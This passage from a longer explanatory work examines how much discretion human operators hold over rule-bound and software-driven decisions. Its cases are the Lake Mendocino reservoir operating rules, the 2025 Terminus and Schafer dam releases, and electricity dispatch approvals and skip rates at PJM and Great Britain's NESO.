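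The committee then asked the Corps for a "major planned deviation." The Corps granted one for the 2019 water year, which ran from October 2018 to September 2019, and the committee applied again in July 2019 for the following year. It sent the second application to the commander of the San Francisco District with an explanation of why the old rule was failing, the results of the virtual trial, a review of the previous year's operations, an environmental assessment and a table of maximum storage for every day of the year. The winter limit would rise by 11,650 acre-feet, to 80,050. The spring limit would then climb more slowly than before and reach the usual 111,000 in mid-May.

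The application stated that the forecasting model would "inform (but not control)" operations and that the Corps's operators would keep full authority. The committee asked for a decision within two months. It submitted the request partly on behalf of the Corps, which was both a member of the committee and the body that would approve the request. This helped ensure that the operators could work with the proposal, but it made the approval less independent.

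The first two years of deviations had very different weather. The 2019 water year was wet. Operators kept water from the first large storm that the old rule would have required them to release, then released more before later storms when forecasts showed them coming. According to the Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee, the lake stayed well below its emergency spillway and ended the season with at least as much water as in a simulation of the old rule. There was so much rain that the extra storage was not needed. It was needed in the 2020 water year, the third driest in a 127-year record. Sonoma Water estimates that the deviation increased stored water by 19 per cent, or over 11,000 acre-feet, which was nearly all the deviation allowed.

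The storage figure is fairly strong evidence that the method saves water, although it comes from an agency that wanted the water and relies on an estimate of how much the reservoir would have held under the old rule. The evidence on flood safety is weaker. The old curve protected against a major storm arriving with too little warning, and one wet winter and one dry one are too few to show how often that will happen.

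After further deviations, the Corps signed a revised manual in October 2025. It lets the Corps store up to 11,650 acre-feet in the flood control space, at its discretion, when forecasts and decision tools indicate that this is safe. The Corps' *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), a notice about the draft environmental assessment, tied that discretion to five-day river forecasts from the National Weather Service. These forecasts are deterministic, so they give one predicted flow for each time instead of a range. A single prediction is easier to check against a rule, but it does not show the manager how uncertain it is.

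Operators can clear 11,650 acre-feet in five days with a moderate release, about 1,200 cubic feet per second (34 cubic metres per second) more than the inflow. If they took a day to decide, they would have to release nearly 1,500 cubic feet per second more than the inflow. They also try to keep the river downstream at Hopland below 8,000 cubic feet per second, the flow at which minor flooding begins, so they need to act before tributaries have filled the river.

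Under the new manual, a water manager can decide within a day to keep water that the old rule would have required them to release. That permission was added to the manual eleven years after the committee formed.

### Terminus and Schafer dams

In January 2025 the Corps released water from two other California dams for a different reason. President Trump had issued an executive order telling federal agencies to "maximize" water deliveries in California, and he wanted more water to reach the Los Angeles area after its wildfires. On 29 January, five days after the order, the Corps's Sacramento District began reviewing its authority and its reservoir levels. The next evening it opened the gates at Terminus Dam on Lake Kaweah and Schafer Dam on Success Lake.

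The Los Angeles Times' *Water officials knew that opening dams to meet Trump's wishes was ill-advised* reports on a memo of 3 February in which the district's commander, Colonel Chad Caldwell, described the decision. Caldwell wrote that he had authority to release the water under flood control procedures. He also wrote that he received the task in conversation with the Corps's commanding general, Lieutenant General William Graham, and the commander of its South Pacific Division, Colonel James Handura. When lawmakers asked why the Corps was releasing water that farmers would normally save for summer, Caldwell said it was acting on the president's order.

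The release could not achieve its purpose. Caldwell's staff had noted that the water "could not be delivered to Southern California directly". Getting it there would have required the state's cooperation and pumping through a rarely used connection to the state's aqueducts. At about 3.30 p.m. on 30 January, hours before the gates opened, Caldwell telephoned the state's water director and the regional head of the Bureau of Reclamation. Both told him they needed more time and probably could not use the water. Los Angeles already had ample water for firefighting.

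Local water managers also objected that a sudden surge could cause flooding, and the district cut its planned flows substantially before the release began. It cut them again on 31 January after talking with the managers again. On 2 February a superior told Caldwell's team to return the flows to their normal low levels. Trump had announced a release of 5.2 billion gallons, but the dams released about 2.5 billion, or some 7,700 acre-feet. Local agencies steered the water into basins where it could soak into the ground. Denise England, who manages the county's flood control district, said farmland might well have flooded without the agencies' quick work.

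England had learned of the plan by email earlier on the day of the release. The Corps's regulation makes its water managers responsible for announcing changes in releases as far in advance as possible. The Corps could give only a few hours' notice because it had chosen to start that evening, although no storm required it to hurry.

### Discretion, exceptions and commands

At Lake Mendocino, the Corps first departed from the curve with case-by-case approval and later wrote the same discretion into the manual. At Terminus and Schafer, the departure from usual practice was ordered. In all three cases a person could change the release, but that person did not have the same control in each.

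| Condition | Discretion in the manual: Mendocino since 2025 | Approved exception: Mendocino, 2019 and 2020 | Command: Terminus and Schafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Forecasts and decision tools | The same, after several years of study | Staff knew the water could not reach Los Angeles directly |
| Time | A manager can decide on the day | Months to get approval, then decisions on the day | About a day from review to release |
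| Authority | The Corps may hold up to 11,650 acre-feet | The same limit, for one year at a time | The colonel claimed it, but his superiors directed its use |
| Means | Working gates, limited by safe flows downstream | The same | Working gates, which the district also used to cut the flow |
| Freedom from penalty | Uncertain if a flood follows | Better, because superiors approved the plan | Doubtful for an officer who refuses |

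An approved exception gives a manager the best protection from blame, because more senior people have examined the reasons beforehand. But it helps little with a storm three days away unless it has already been approved. The Mendocino deviations were approved in summer and covered a range of decisions that operators would make in winter. Once the season started, the operators had nearly the same control as they have under the new manual, but they could lose it when the year ended.

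Writing discretion into the manual removes that annual uncertainty but may expose the manager to more blame. Under the old curve, a manager who released water in December 2012 had done the only thing the rule allowed. Now the manual allows a manager to keep the water or release it. If the manager keeps it and a flood follows, the manager can cite the manual to show that the decision was allowed, but not that it was wise. Showing that will require a record of the forecast and the reasons for relying on it.

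Caldwell and his staff had real control over the size of the release. He had good information and working gates, and they changed the flow for a good reason, the risk of flooding. His control over whether to release any water at all looks much weaker. Ann Willis of the environmental group American Rivers, who once worked for the Corps, found it troubling that officials did not feel able to delay until someone could use the water. This is an inference from the memo, which records no threat of punishment, and nobody has shown what would have happened if Caldwell had refused. But he answered to both of the officers who gave him the task, and an officer in that position could reasonably expect to face consequences for refusing.

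### How much discretion to allow

One argument for tight limits is that water agencies and farmers gain from a fuller reservoir, while people downstream face the flood if the forecast is wrong. A fixed limit protects those people from a manager who is overconfident or under pressure from water users, and it lets them know what to expect. Another argument is that a manager who may depart from normal practice for good reasons can also be ordered to do so for bad ones. Caldwell could describe the January release as an exercise of existing authority because that authority was so broad. A rule banning releases above the normal winter flow unless the reservoir was over its limit or a storm was coming would have given him better grounds to refuse.

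The usual safeguard, requiring the district to get permission from the division above it, would not have helped at Terminus and Schafer, because the division commander took part in the conversation that led to the release. Requiring approval from above guards against a careless or overconfident subordinate but does nothing about a bad instruction from the top.

The case against tight limits is that the rule itself may be wrong. *Adapting to Change* (Belin, 2018) argues that flood risks will grow if the Corps keeps strictly to outdated manuals. *Application of forecast-informed reservoir operations at US Army Corps of Engineers dams* (Forbis and Ly, 2025) adds that manuals can be decades old and may reflect neither changes in the watershed nor the benefits of modern forecasts. Lake Mendocino's manual had both problems. In 2012 the rule there required a bad decision, so tight limits did not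 prevent it. Tight limits can also lead to hidden departures, as with the unapproved changes that GAO found in one district.

Both arguments are sound, and they support different kinds of limit. Lake Mendocino's manual limits the water at stake to an amount that operators can plausibly release within the forecast period, and leaves the daily decision to people who can see the forecast. That seems better than forbidding judgement altogether. The limit would need tightening if forecasts proved less reliable than the trials suggested, and could be loosened if they improved.

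The committee's 2019 request included a provision that might guard against bad orders, which the limit on quantity does not do. It let the Corps release water from below the normal storage limit ahead of a storm only if the forecasting tools recommended it and the local water agency agreed, in coordination with the federal fisheries service. The agency did not answer to the Corps's commanders and would lose the water if the storm did not arrive. At Terminus and Schafer, local managers had no such right of refusal, yet their objections reduced the flow. Requiring their agreement could have stopped a release that served no local purpose. Waiting for agreement would take too long when a dam is in immediate danger and the operator has to open the gates first and write the report that evening.

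## How dispatch algorithms decide what power plants produce

A water manager who is unsure what to do can often leave the water in the reservoir overnight. A grid dispatcher can't wait, because although batteries can store some electricity, the power that plants and batteries feed into the grid has to match what customers draw at every moment. Software has therefore taken over more of the dispatcher's work than of the water manager's, and many of the decisions left to people concern the figures it uses.

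### Why supply must match demand at every moment

Most large generators on a grid spin in step. In North America, they normally produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. When customers use more power than the plants supply, the spinning generators make up the difference from their own energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When the plants supply too much, the frequency rises. A large drop in frequency can damage equipment and set off failures across the grid.

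The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, divides the response to an imbalance into stages.

| Stage | Typical time | What responds | What a dispatcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | The momentum of the spinning generators | Nothing |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | Speed controls at each plant | Nothing |
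| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | A central computer that signals plants | Watches, and adjusts plants if needed |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Reserve plants | Gets reserves into place |

The speed controls, called governors, work much like cruise control in a car. At a typical setting, a governor would raise a plant's output by its full capacity if frequency fell by 3 hertz, so it raises output by 1 per cent of capacity for a fall of 0.03 hertz. Governors can stop a fall in frequency, but they do not return it to 60 hertz. In a severe shortage, relays automatically cut off some customers.

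Automatic generation control (AGC) brings the frequency back. A computer at the grid company collects readings every two to six seconds, calculates how far its area is from balance, and signals certain plants to raise or lower their output. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is

imbalance = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *K* × (frequency − 60)

where *K* is the area's share of the duty to support the frequency, in megawatts per hertz. In one of NERC's examples, an area has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is taking 310. The frequency is 60.01 hertz and *K* is 500. The imbalance is −10 + 5 = −5, so plants in the area should produce 5 MW more. A dispatcher who looked only at the frequency, which is slightly high, would probably have lowered their output.

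ERCOT, the company that operates most of the Texas grid, runs its version of this program every four seconds, according to its training course *Real-Time Market Operations* (2026). That makes 10,800 runs in a 12-hour shift, so nobody could approve each one.

### From telephones to five-minute dispatch

AGC restores the balance but does not by itself find the cheapest way to do so. For decades, dispatchers worked that out themselves. *Early Load Dispatch*, a collection of articles from the archives of Los Angeles's power department, describes how they did it there. In 1930, they calculated how much power the water in the city's aqueduct could generate, then scheduled the plants and purchases from another company. By 1957, they sat at telephone desks inside a circular diagram of the network and used magnets to mark which switches had changed. They usually prepared the plants' schedules several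 days ahead.

These dispatchers knew their customers well. Their charts from the 1930s showed that demand peaked between 5.30 and 6 in the evening, when lights were on at home and factories were still finishing the day. Demand was also high on Tuesdays, when thousands of women did the ironing.

To divide production among plants cheaply, a dispatcher needed to know what a little more power from each would cost. An early patent, *Electric power transmission computer*, explains that this was easy to work out at the plant itself from fuel prices and other known costs. The energy lost along the lines was much harder to calculate, so dispatchers ignored it or used rough figures. Engineers had written down the underlying mathematics by 1928, according to Overbye's university course *ECEN 615 Methods of Electric Power Systems Analysis* (2025). People still solved the problem by hand until digital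 computers arrived (Texas A&M University, *Lecture 21*, 2022).

In *A New Automatic Dispatching System for Electric Power Systems*, three General Electric engineers, Burnett, Halfhill and Shepard (1956), described a machine that both controlled frequency and shared the load among plants by cost. They wrote that it removed the need for detailed schedules and required little attention from dispatchers. By 1965 computers were also forecasting demand and calculating reserves, according to *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025). Many power companies still kept their older analogue machines for some time, as Cohn (2015) describes in *Transitions From Analog to Digital Computing in Electric Power Systems*.

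Keeping every line within its limit required far more arithmetic. Calculating the flows uses a table with a row and a column for each location on the grid, and early computers could not handle the tables for large networks. Nearly all the entries are zeros, because most locations connect directly to only a few others. In a test model the size of the northeastern and mid-Atlantic United States, with 25,000 locations, zeros make up 99.986 per cent of the table. In 1967 William Tinney, an engineer at a federal power agency, published a way to skip them. Power companies were by then keen to use such methods, because a blackout in 1965 had cut off 30 million customers.

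Later programs combined the flow calculation with the search for the lowest cost. This method, called security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), typically runs every five minutes and sets a target output for each plant. AGC makes small adjustments around those targets between runs.

### The problem the software solves

Congress defined economic dispatch in 2005 as running plants "at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers", within the operating limits of plants and lines. Let *P*ᵢ be the output of plant *i*, *C*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ) its cost per hour at that output, and *D* the demand. The software must

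minimise *C*₁(*P*₁) + *C*₂(*P*₂) + … + *C*ₙ(*P*ₙ)

subject to:

- total output = *D*
- each plant's output stays between its minimum and maximum
- the flow on each line stays within its limit

"Security-constrained" means the limits must also hold if something fails. A line may have to run below its capacity so that it can carry the extra flow if a neighbouring line goes out of service. Real programs also include other conditions, such as how fast each plant can change its output.

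A power company that owns its plants can use its own production costs to rank the available plants from cheapest to most expensive. This ranking is called the merit order. In a market, the grid company ranks plants by the prices their owners offer, as the Department of Energy's *The Value of Economic Dispatch* (2005) explains. A market's software minimises the total of the offers, so the result is the cheapest to produce only if the offers reflect real costs.

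Without transmission line limits, generation costs the least when the plants run at equal marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh). Suppose one plant's marginal cost is $25 and another's is $31. Moving 1 MW of output from the second plant to the first saves about $6 an hour. As more output moves, the first plant's marginal cost usually rises and the second's falls, until the two are equal and moving more saves nothing.

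The same rule follows from calculus. Leaving out the plant and line limits, the standard method is to add the demand requirement to the total cost, multiplied by an unknown price *λ* (lambda):

*L* = Σ*C*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ) + *λ*(*D* − Σ*P*ᵢ)

At the minimum, a small change in any plant's output must leave *L* unchanged, so its derivative with respect to each *P*ᵢ is zero:

*C*ᵢ′(*P*ᵢ) − *λ* = 0, and therefore *C*ᵢ′(*P*ᵢ) = *λ* for every plant

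*C*ᵢ′ is the marginal cost of plant *i*. Since *λ* is the same for every plant, their marginal costs must be equal, and *λ* is the cost of supplying one more MWh. As long as no plant's marginal cost falls when it produces more, outputs that meet this condition have the lowest total cost. A plant at its maximum output is an exception, because it may have a lower marginal cost but cannot produce more.

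Line losses change the comparison slightly. Lecture slides from Texas A&M University (2026) show each plant's marginal cost divided by the share of its last megawatt that reaches customers. If 5 per cent is lost in transmission, a marginal cost of $28 counts as $28 ÷ 0.95, or about $29.47.

### A worked example with two plants

Two imaginary plants have marginal costs of 10 + 0.1*P*₁ and 16 + 0.1*P*₂ dollars per MWh, and demand is 300 MW. Setting the marginal costs equal gives

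10 + 0.1*P*₁ = 16 + 0.1*P*₂, so *P*₁ − *P*₂ = 60

Since the outputs add up to 300, the first plant produces 180 MW and the second 120. Both marginal costs are then $28, which is the price.

Now suppose the first plant is at one end of a line that can carry only 150 MW, and the second plant and the customers are at the other end. The table shows the results with that limit, with 20 MW of load bias (an amount that an operator adds to the demand forecast), and with both.

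| Case | Plant 1 (MW) | Plant 2 (MW) | Marginal cost 1 | Marginal cost 2 | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line limit | 180 | 120 | $28 | $28 | $6,060 |
| Line limit of 150 MW | 150 | 150 | $25 | $31 | $6,150 |
| 20 MW of load bias, no line limit | 190 | 130 | $29 | $29 | $6,630 |
| Both | 150 | 170 | $25 | $33 | $6,790 |

With the line full, only the second plant can serve another megawatt of demand, so power costs $31 where the customers are and $25 at the first plant. This is why many electricity markets charge different prices in different places. The line's limit raises the total cost by $90 an hour. If an engineer decided that the line could safely carry 160 MW, the total would fall by $50 an hour, and both plants would receive new instructions.

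The effect of load bias also depends on the line's limit. With no limit, the plants share the extra 20 MW equally and the price rises by $1, to $29. With the line full, the second plant has to supply all 20 MW, and the customers' price rises by $2, to $33. If the original forecast was right, the plants will produce 20 MW too much and AGC will have to reduce their output.

### What people still decide

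The software treats most of the following decisions as given.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Regulators and the grid company | Months or years ahead |
| Which plants to start | Plant owners and the grid company, with software | Hours or days ahead |
| Line limits | Engineers, with adjustments by dispatchers | Before a run |
| Demand forecast and load bias | Forecasting software, with adjustments by dispatchers | Before a run |
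| Manual instructions to a plant | Dispatchers | At any time |

At PJM, whose grid stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, the operators' inputs include load bias, hydropower schedules and settings for the line limits. Shah (2024), in *RTSCED and 5 Minute Dispatch*, lists two of those settings. One is the percentage of its limit that a line may carry. In the example, a setting of 95 per cent would allow only 142.5 MW on a line with a 150 MW limit. The other setting caps the cost of relieving an overloaded line. With a cap of $5 for each megawatt of relief, the same line would carry 155 MW, because removing the last 5 MW would cost more than the cap allows. By changing the cap, an operator can therefore decide whether the software treats a limit as firm.

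SCED can usually choose only among plants that are already running or ready to run. Many plants take hours to start, so an earlier calculation, called unit commitment, selects them in advance. Suppose demand in the example drops to 100 MW overnight and the second plant cannot run below 50 MW. Running both plants at 50 MW costs $1,550 an hour, while the first plant alone could meet demand for $1,500. Shutting the second plant down for eight hours therefore saves $400, which is worthwhile only if restarting it costs less. With many plants, the number of possible combinations of running and idle plants is enormous.

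People also choose the method for solving this problem. In 1999 the software developer Robert Bixby used a personal computer to solve a week-long commitment problem in 22 minutes, after the power industry's computers had failed to solve it. The industry's usual method had made no progress on a two-day version after eight hours. The industry still waited six years to adopt the newer method, according to Richard O'Neill, then an economist at the federal regulator. O'Neill told Cohn and colleagues that PJM saved $500 million after adopting it. He suspected that replacing one part of the old software was difficult and costly, and said companies feared that any change might cause a problem on the grid.

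Some instructions bypass SCED. In Texas, the software can call on reserves from plants that are already running, but an operator has to instruct plants that are switched off.

Market rules determine which plants the software can choose from and what their owners earn. Independent plant owners had complained that power companies used dispatch to favour their own plants. The Department of Energy concluded in 2005 that the optimisation was "relatively mechanical" and that the obstacles were more likely to be rules and practices that kept plants out of it, such as those governing access to contracts and transmission lines. A later department report found that the details of dispatch and its constraints vary widely between operators, so PJM's settings may not match those elsewhere.

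In Texas the software runs twice in each cycle, and the second run caps some offers to limit what plants behind congested lines can charge. Payment rules can undermine a correct dispatch. In a proposal published in the Federal Register (2015), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected that some grid companies dispatched plants every five minutes but paid them the average price for the hour.

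Suppose the price is $30 for eleven intervals and $630 for one, an average of $80. A plant with a marginal cost of $100 that produces 5 MWh in the expensive interval, and nothing in the others, spends $500 and receives $400 under the hourly rule. At the five-minute price it would receive $3,150. The hourly rule therefore makes the plant lose money by following the software's correct instruction, unless the grid company makes up the difference separately. The commission adopted the change to five-minute payment in 2016.

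### Why nobody can check each solution by hand

Even on a tiny grid, the software's answer can look wrong. In one of Overbye's examples, identical lines connect three locations in a triangle, and each line can carry 100 MW. A plant at the first location charges $10 per MWh, one at the second charges $12, and customers at the third use 180 MW. The first plant is cheaper but cannot supply all 180 MW, because two thirds of its power would take the direct line and overload it. The software therefore assigns 120 MW to the first plant and 60 MW to the second.

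If the customers then want one more megawatt, the correct response is to raise the second plant by 2 MW and lower the cheaper plant by 1 MW. The second plant sends a third of its extra output through the full line, which adds two-thirds of a megawatt, and lowering the cheaper plant removes the same amount. The extra megawatt costs 2 × $12 − $10 = $14, more than either plant charges. A dispatcher who saw only that demand had risen and the cheaper plant had been turned down could easily suspect a fault.

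Dispatch on a real grid has to account for thousands of lines and many possible failures. In 2024 PJM's program ran five cases every five minutes. Solving them took about a minute and a half, which left about two minutes for review. On a grid with 500 plants, a reviewer would have about a quarter of a second for each plant's instruction in a single case, too little time to read it, let alone recalculate it.

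A computer can check a proposed solution more easily than it can find one, because it only has to confirm that the outputs add up to demand and that the marginal costs fit the limits. A person can do this in seconds for two plants, but checking a whole grid takes another program, which the dispatcher would also have to trust.

The dispatcher can check whether the figures going into the calculation match the grid, such as whether demand is running ahead of the forecast or whether a line that the program counts as in service is actually switched off. A sudden jump in a price is a reason to look for a bad input, although it may also reflect a real shortage. Dispatchers can most plausibly exercise effective control over SCED through these checks, which depend more on knowledge of the grid than on the ability to redo the mathematics.

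Shah describes how such a mismatch can arise. The owner of a solar farm has told PJM that it can produce up to 100 MW, but it is producing only 50. A nearby line is overloaded, and more power from the farm would relieve it. SCED therefore instructs the farm to produce 100 MW and treats the overload as solved. The line stays overloaded because the extra 50 MW never arrives. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem, since the calculation was correct for the figures it received. A dispatcher can see the problem by comparing the solution with the measured flow on the line, and then has to instruct another plant to relieve the line.

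## Approving and overriding dispatch decisions in the control room

Dispatchers who cannot check the software's calculations can still reject its solution. Figures from two grid companies give some idea of how often they do so, though both sets are easy to misread. The figures from PJM, the largest grid company in the United States, show which of several solutions dispatchers approved. Those from Great Britain show how often dispatchers used a more expensive plant or battery when a cheaper one appeared to be available.

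### Three solutions and three buttons

In 2019 PJM's dispatch software ran about every three minutes, and each run produced three solutions, which PJM calls cases. The cases differed in load bias, the adjustment to the demand forecast. The dispatcher approved one by pressing a button marked +, 0 or −, and the software then sent that case's instructions to the plants. If the dispatcher approved none, no new instructions went out.

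PJM's *SCED Case Input Bias* (2020) told dispatchers to pick the case that would keep the area's imbalance within its limits, while considering overloaded lines. The instruction sets a goal and leaves the dispatcher to judge which case will meet it. If demand has exceeded the forecast for half an hour, for example, the dispatcher has a reason to press +. But the software spreads the bias over PJM's whole territory, so a dispatcher cannot use it to correct a forecast that is wrong only around Chicago.

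Josyula (2019), in *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing*, presented data on these choices for Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's market. From January to May 2019 the average bias across all cases was −551 MW. It was negative in 73 per cent of cases, positive in 15 per cent and zero in 12 per cent. These figures include cases that no dispatcher chose. PJM's figures for May 2020 cover only approved cases:

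| Case | Share of approved cases | Average bias (MW) | Range (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand (−) | 26% | −691 | −2,600 to 1,200 |
| Base (0) | 51% | −186 | −2,500 to 1,500 |
| High demand (+) | 23% | 325 | −1,500 to 2,000 |

PJM numbers the cases in its data, and the labels used here are based on the averages. Dispatchers chose a case other than the base case about half the time. Even the base case usually included an adjustment, or bias, so pressing 0 usually did not mean accepting the forecast unchanged. PJM advised dispatchers to keep the bias within 1,000 MW of zero in normal conditions, but some approved cases went well beyond that. PJM's software could also set the bias automatically, so not all of it came from dispatchers.

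### Why so few shortage cases won approval

Dispatchers approved 62,252 of the 242,076 cases that the software solved in those five months of 2019, or 25.7 per cent. They had three cases to choose from in each run, so the rate could hardly exceed a third even if they took the software's advice every time. If they never approved two cases from the same run, they approved a case in about 77 per cent of the roughly 80,700 runs and none in the rest.

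They treated 2,341 cases very differently. In these cases, the software could not find enough reserves, the spare capacity a grid company keeps for sudden failures.

| | Solved | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 242,076 | 62,252 | 25.7% |
| Cases with a reserve shortage | 2,341 | 28 | 1.2% |

Dispatchers approved 28 shortage cases, but at the general approval rate they would have approved about 602. Their choices affected prices as well as plant output, because PJM used about 62 per cent of approved cases to set prices. It used 20 of the 28 approved shortage cases this way, and a shortage normally pushes prices up sharply.

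A dispatcher could have produced part of this pattern without noticing the shortages. Higher demand leaves less spare capacity, so shortages may have appeared mostly in the high-demand case. A dispatcher who always pressed 0 in that case, out of habit, would have approved almost none of them.

In May 2020, dispatchers chose the high-demand case for 23 per cent of their approvals. If they did the same in 2019, they approved roughly 17.6 per cent of all high-demand cases. Even if every shortage case was a high-demand case, that rate would have produced about 410 approvals instead of 28. Clustering can therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, unless dispatchers' habits changed a great deal between the two years or the shortages came when + was clearly the wrong button.

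The figures suggest that dispatchers made a real choice, but they don't show whether dispatchers chose well. A dispatcher might refuse a shortage case because its demand figure is too high, because the next run will probably clear the shortage, or because a telephone call to a plant will solve it. A dispatcher might also refuse to avoid explaining a price spike. All of these reasons leave the same record. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to compare each refusal with what happened to reserves over the next 15 minutes, which Josyula's counts do not show. Some of the shortages were also small, since the monitor counted any case that fell short of the minimum requirement plus a 190 MW margin.

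The PJM committee behind the review wanted it to cover the criteria for approving cases and the reasons for refusing them. PJM's 2020 guidance told dispatchers to keep the imbalance within limits, but still left them to decide what to do about a shortage.

### From three cases to five

PJM moved to its present five-minute cycle on 1 November 2021. By 2024, dispatchers had about two minutes to review five cases and choose one. Shah notes that they can also order an extra run. Monthly approvals had already fallen before that change, from 12,890 in May 2019 to 9,416 in May 2020, or about one every five minutes.

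A dispatcher who approves one case in every run has an approval rate of 33 per cent when there are three cases and 20 per cent when there are five. An auditor comparing the two rates might conclude that dispatchers had become more sceptical of the software, when only the number of cases on the screen had changed.

PJM now publishes the dates of approved shortage cases and the reasons for them. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, list 34 cases on eight days in February 2026. Demand exceeded the forecast on all eight days, often near the morning peak. Their July report lists eight cases for June. On one evening, solar output fell faster than steam plants could replace it. On another, dispatchers approved one shortage case after an unexpected loss of generation and recovered before approving a second.

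Dispatchers approved more shortage cases in February 2026 than in the first five months of 2019. This does not show that they had become more willing to approve them, because Smith and Kimmel do not give the number of shortage cases that the software produced. Smith and Kimmel also give reasons only for approvals. In 2019, dispatchers left 2,313 shortage cases unapproved, and their judgement differs from the software's answer in such refusals. Reasons for even a sample of refusals would reveal more about that judgement than reasons for every approval.

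### How Great Britain counts skips

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs Great Britain's grid. Plants and batteries, which it calls units, submit prices to a market called the Balancing Mechanism. An offer is a unit's price for producing more, and a bid is its price for producing less or, for a battery, for charging. NESO's dispatchers, whom it calls control room engineers, accept offers when the grid is short of power and bids when it has too much. A skip occurs when they instruct a dearer unit although a cheaper one appeared to be available. The basic formula is

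skip rate = cheaper energy passed over ÷ total energy accepted

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) gives an example with eleven offers of 1 MWh each, ranked from 1 (the cheapest) to 11. The dispatcher needs 5 MWh and accepts offers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. The dispatcher skipped offers 3 and 4, which were among the five cheapest, so the skip rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent.

Now suppose that offer 3 came from a unit on standby to correct the grid's frequency, and that the dispatcher accepted offer 9 to prepare another unit for the same duty. NESO can leave both offers out of the calculation. That leaves 4 MWh, for which the cheapest offers were 1, 2, 4 and 5. The dispatcher passed over only offer 4, so the same decisions now give a skip rate of 25 per cent.

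NESO's *Skip rates* defines two official rates, which use different totals:

- The All-Balancing Mechanism skip rate divides the skipped energy by everything that dispatchers accepted, including actions to protect the network.
- The Post-System Action skip rate divides it by energy actions only, which dispatchers take to match supply with demand.

NESO usually quotes the second rate, which it calculates for each five-minute period after several rounds of exclusions. These remove, for example, wind farms that cannot produce more and units that need more than half an hour's notice. In the volumes NESO presented in January 2026, skipped energy was 64 per cent of accepted energy before any exclusions, 40 per cent after the fifth round and 37 per cent after the sixth. Modo Energy (2025), a research company that follows the battery market, reports that one round of exclusions cut the All-Balancing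 Mechanism rate for batteries' bids from 82 to 38 per cent. A skip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher states the exclusions.

### Good reasons to pass over a cheaper unit

A dispatcher can have several legitimate reasons to skip a unit:

- Location: more power from the unit would overload a line, or a dearer unit would relieve the line better. A unit that is twice as effective but costs less than twice as much is the better buy.
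- Physical limits: the unit changes its output too slowly, or a battery has too little energy left.
- Security: the grid needs the unit in reserve, or needs it to help control the frequency.
- Cost over a longer period: using the unit later would save more.

The last reason often applies to batteries. Suppose a battery can deliver 10 MWh once today at £80 per MWh. Power from a gas plant would cost £90 per MWh now, and the cheapest alternative to the battery at the evening peak would cost £150.

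| Choice | Cost now | Cost at the peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery now, alternative at the peak | £800 | £1,500 | £2,300 |
| Gas now, battery at the peak | £900 | £800 | £1,700 |

Holding the battery back saves £600. But NESO's method assesses each five-minute period separately, so it records a skip when the dispatcher uses the gas plant instead. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* confirms that skips made to save a battery for later still count.

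### Skip rates since 2025

The skip rate fell from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent in December, as Dyke, in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, reports. Dyke is NESO's director of system operations. The average for the year was 39 per cent, according to Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026). Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, give monthly figures for the following spring:

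| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% |

The skip rate was well below the previous year's in every month, but it hardly changed within 2026. NESO estimates that a skip rate of at least 21 per cent is unavoidable under its current measure, but calls this estimate indicative because it rests on a simplified analysis and limited data. If the unavoidable rate is 21 per cent, the avoidable part halved during 2025, from 22 percentage points to 11.

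NESO credits the fall to better software, more dispatchers assigned to batteries, training, and a display that shows the skip rate in near real time. Batteries saw some of this improvement, with their skip rate falling from 47 to 42 per cent between January and December 2025. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports a larger fall, from an average of 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2026.

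Other evidence is less encouraging for battery owners. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports that batteries offered NESO more than twice as much energy in June to August 2026 as a year earlier, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount. Batteries earned at a rate of £64,000 per megawatt per year in both summers, although gas and electricity prices were much higher in the second.

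The share of offers accepted is different from a skip rate, despite Modo Energy's title. NESO skips a battery only when it passes over a competitively priced offer, and many of the extra offers may have been too expensive. Expensive gas should have made batteries more competitive, which counts against that explanation, but only the batteries' prices could confirm or rule it out. Kirk Wilson and colleagues say that batteries had more competitively priced energy available in 2026 and that dispatchers used more of it, which left the battery skip rate roughly constant. Their figures and those from ESS News mainly cover the months before the summer that Modo Energy covered. The skip rate could therefore have fallen over the year even as batteries sold a smaller share of what they offered.

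### What skips cost

NESO put the cost of skips in 2025 at about £2.9 million a month, or 3.5 per cent of what it spent on energy actions in the Balancing Mechanism. It compared what it paid in each period with what the cheapest available units would have charged to get this figure. For scale, NESO (2026) reported total balancing costs of £304 million for April 2026.

LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) repeated the calculation for January to September 2025 and got the same result, £26.56 million. NESO had commissioned the review from LCP Delta, which helped design its skip rate. LCP Delta thought the estimate was probably too high for the skips it covers, because it assumes that dispatchers know in advance how much energy they will need and that batteries can deliver in one period after another without running down. When NESO limited each battery to one full cycle a day in the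 calculation, the estimate fell by about a quarter. But the estimate also leaves out actions that dispatchers take to protect the network, which LCP Delta considered a major omission.

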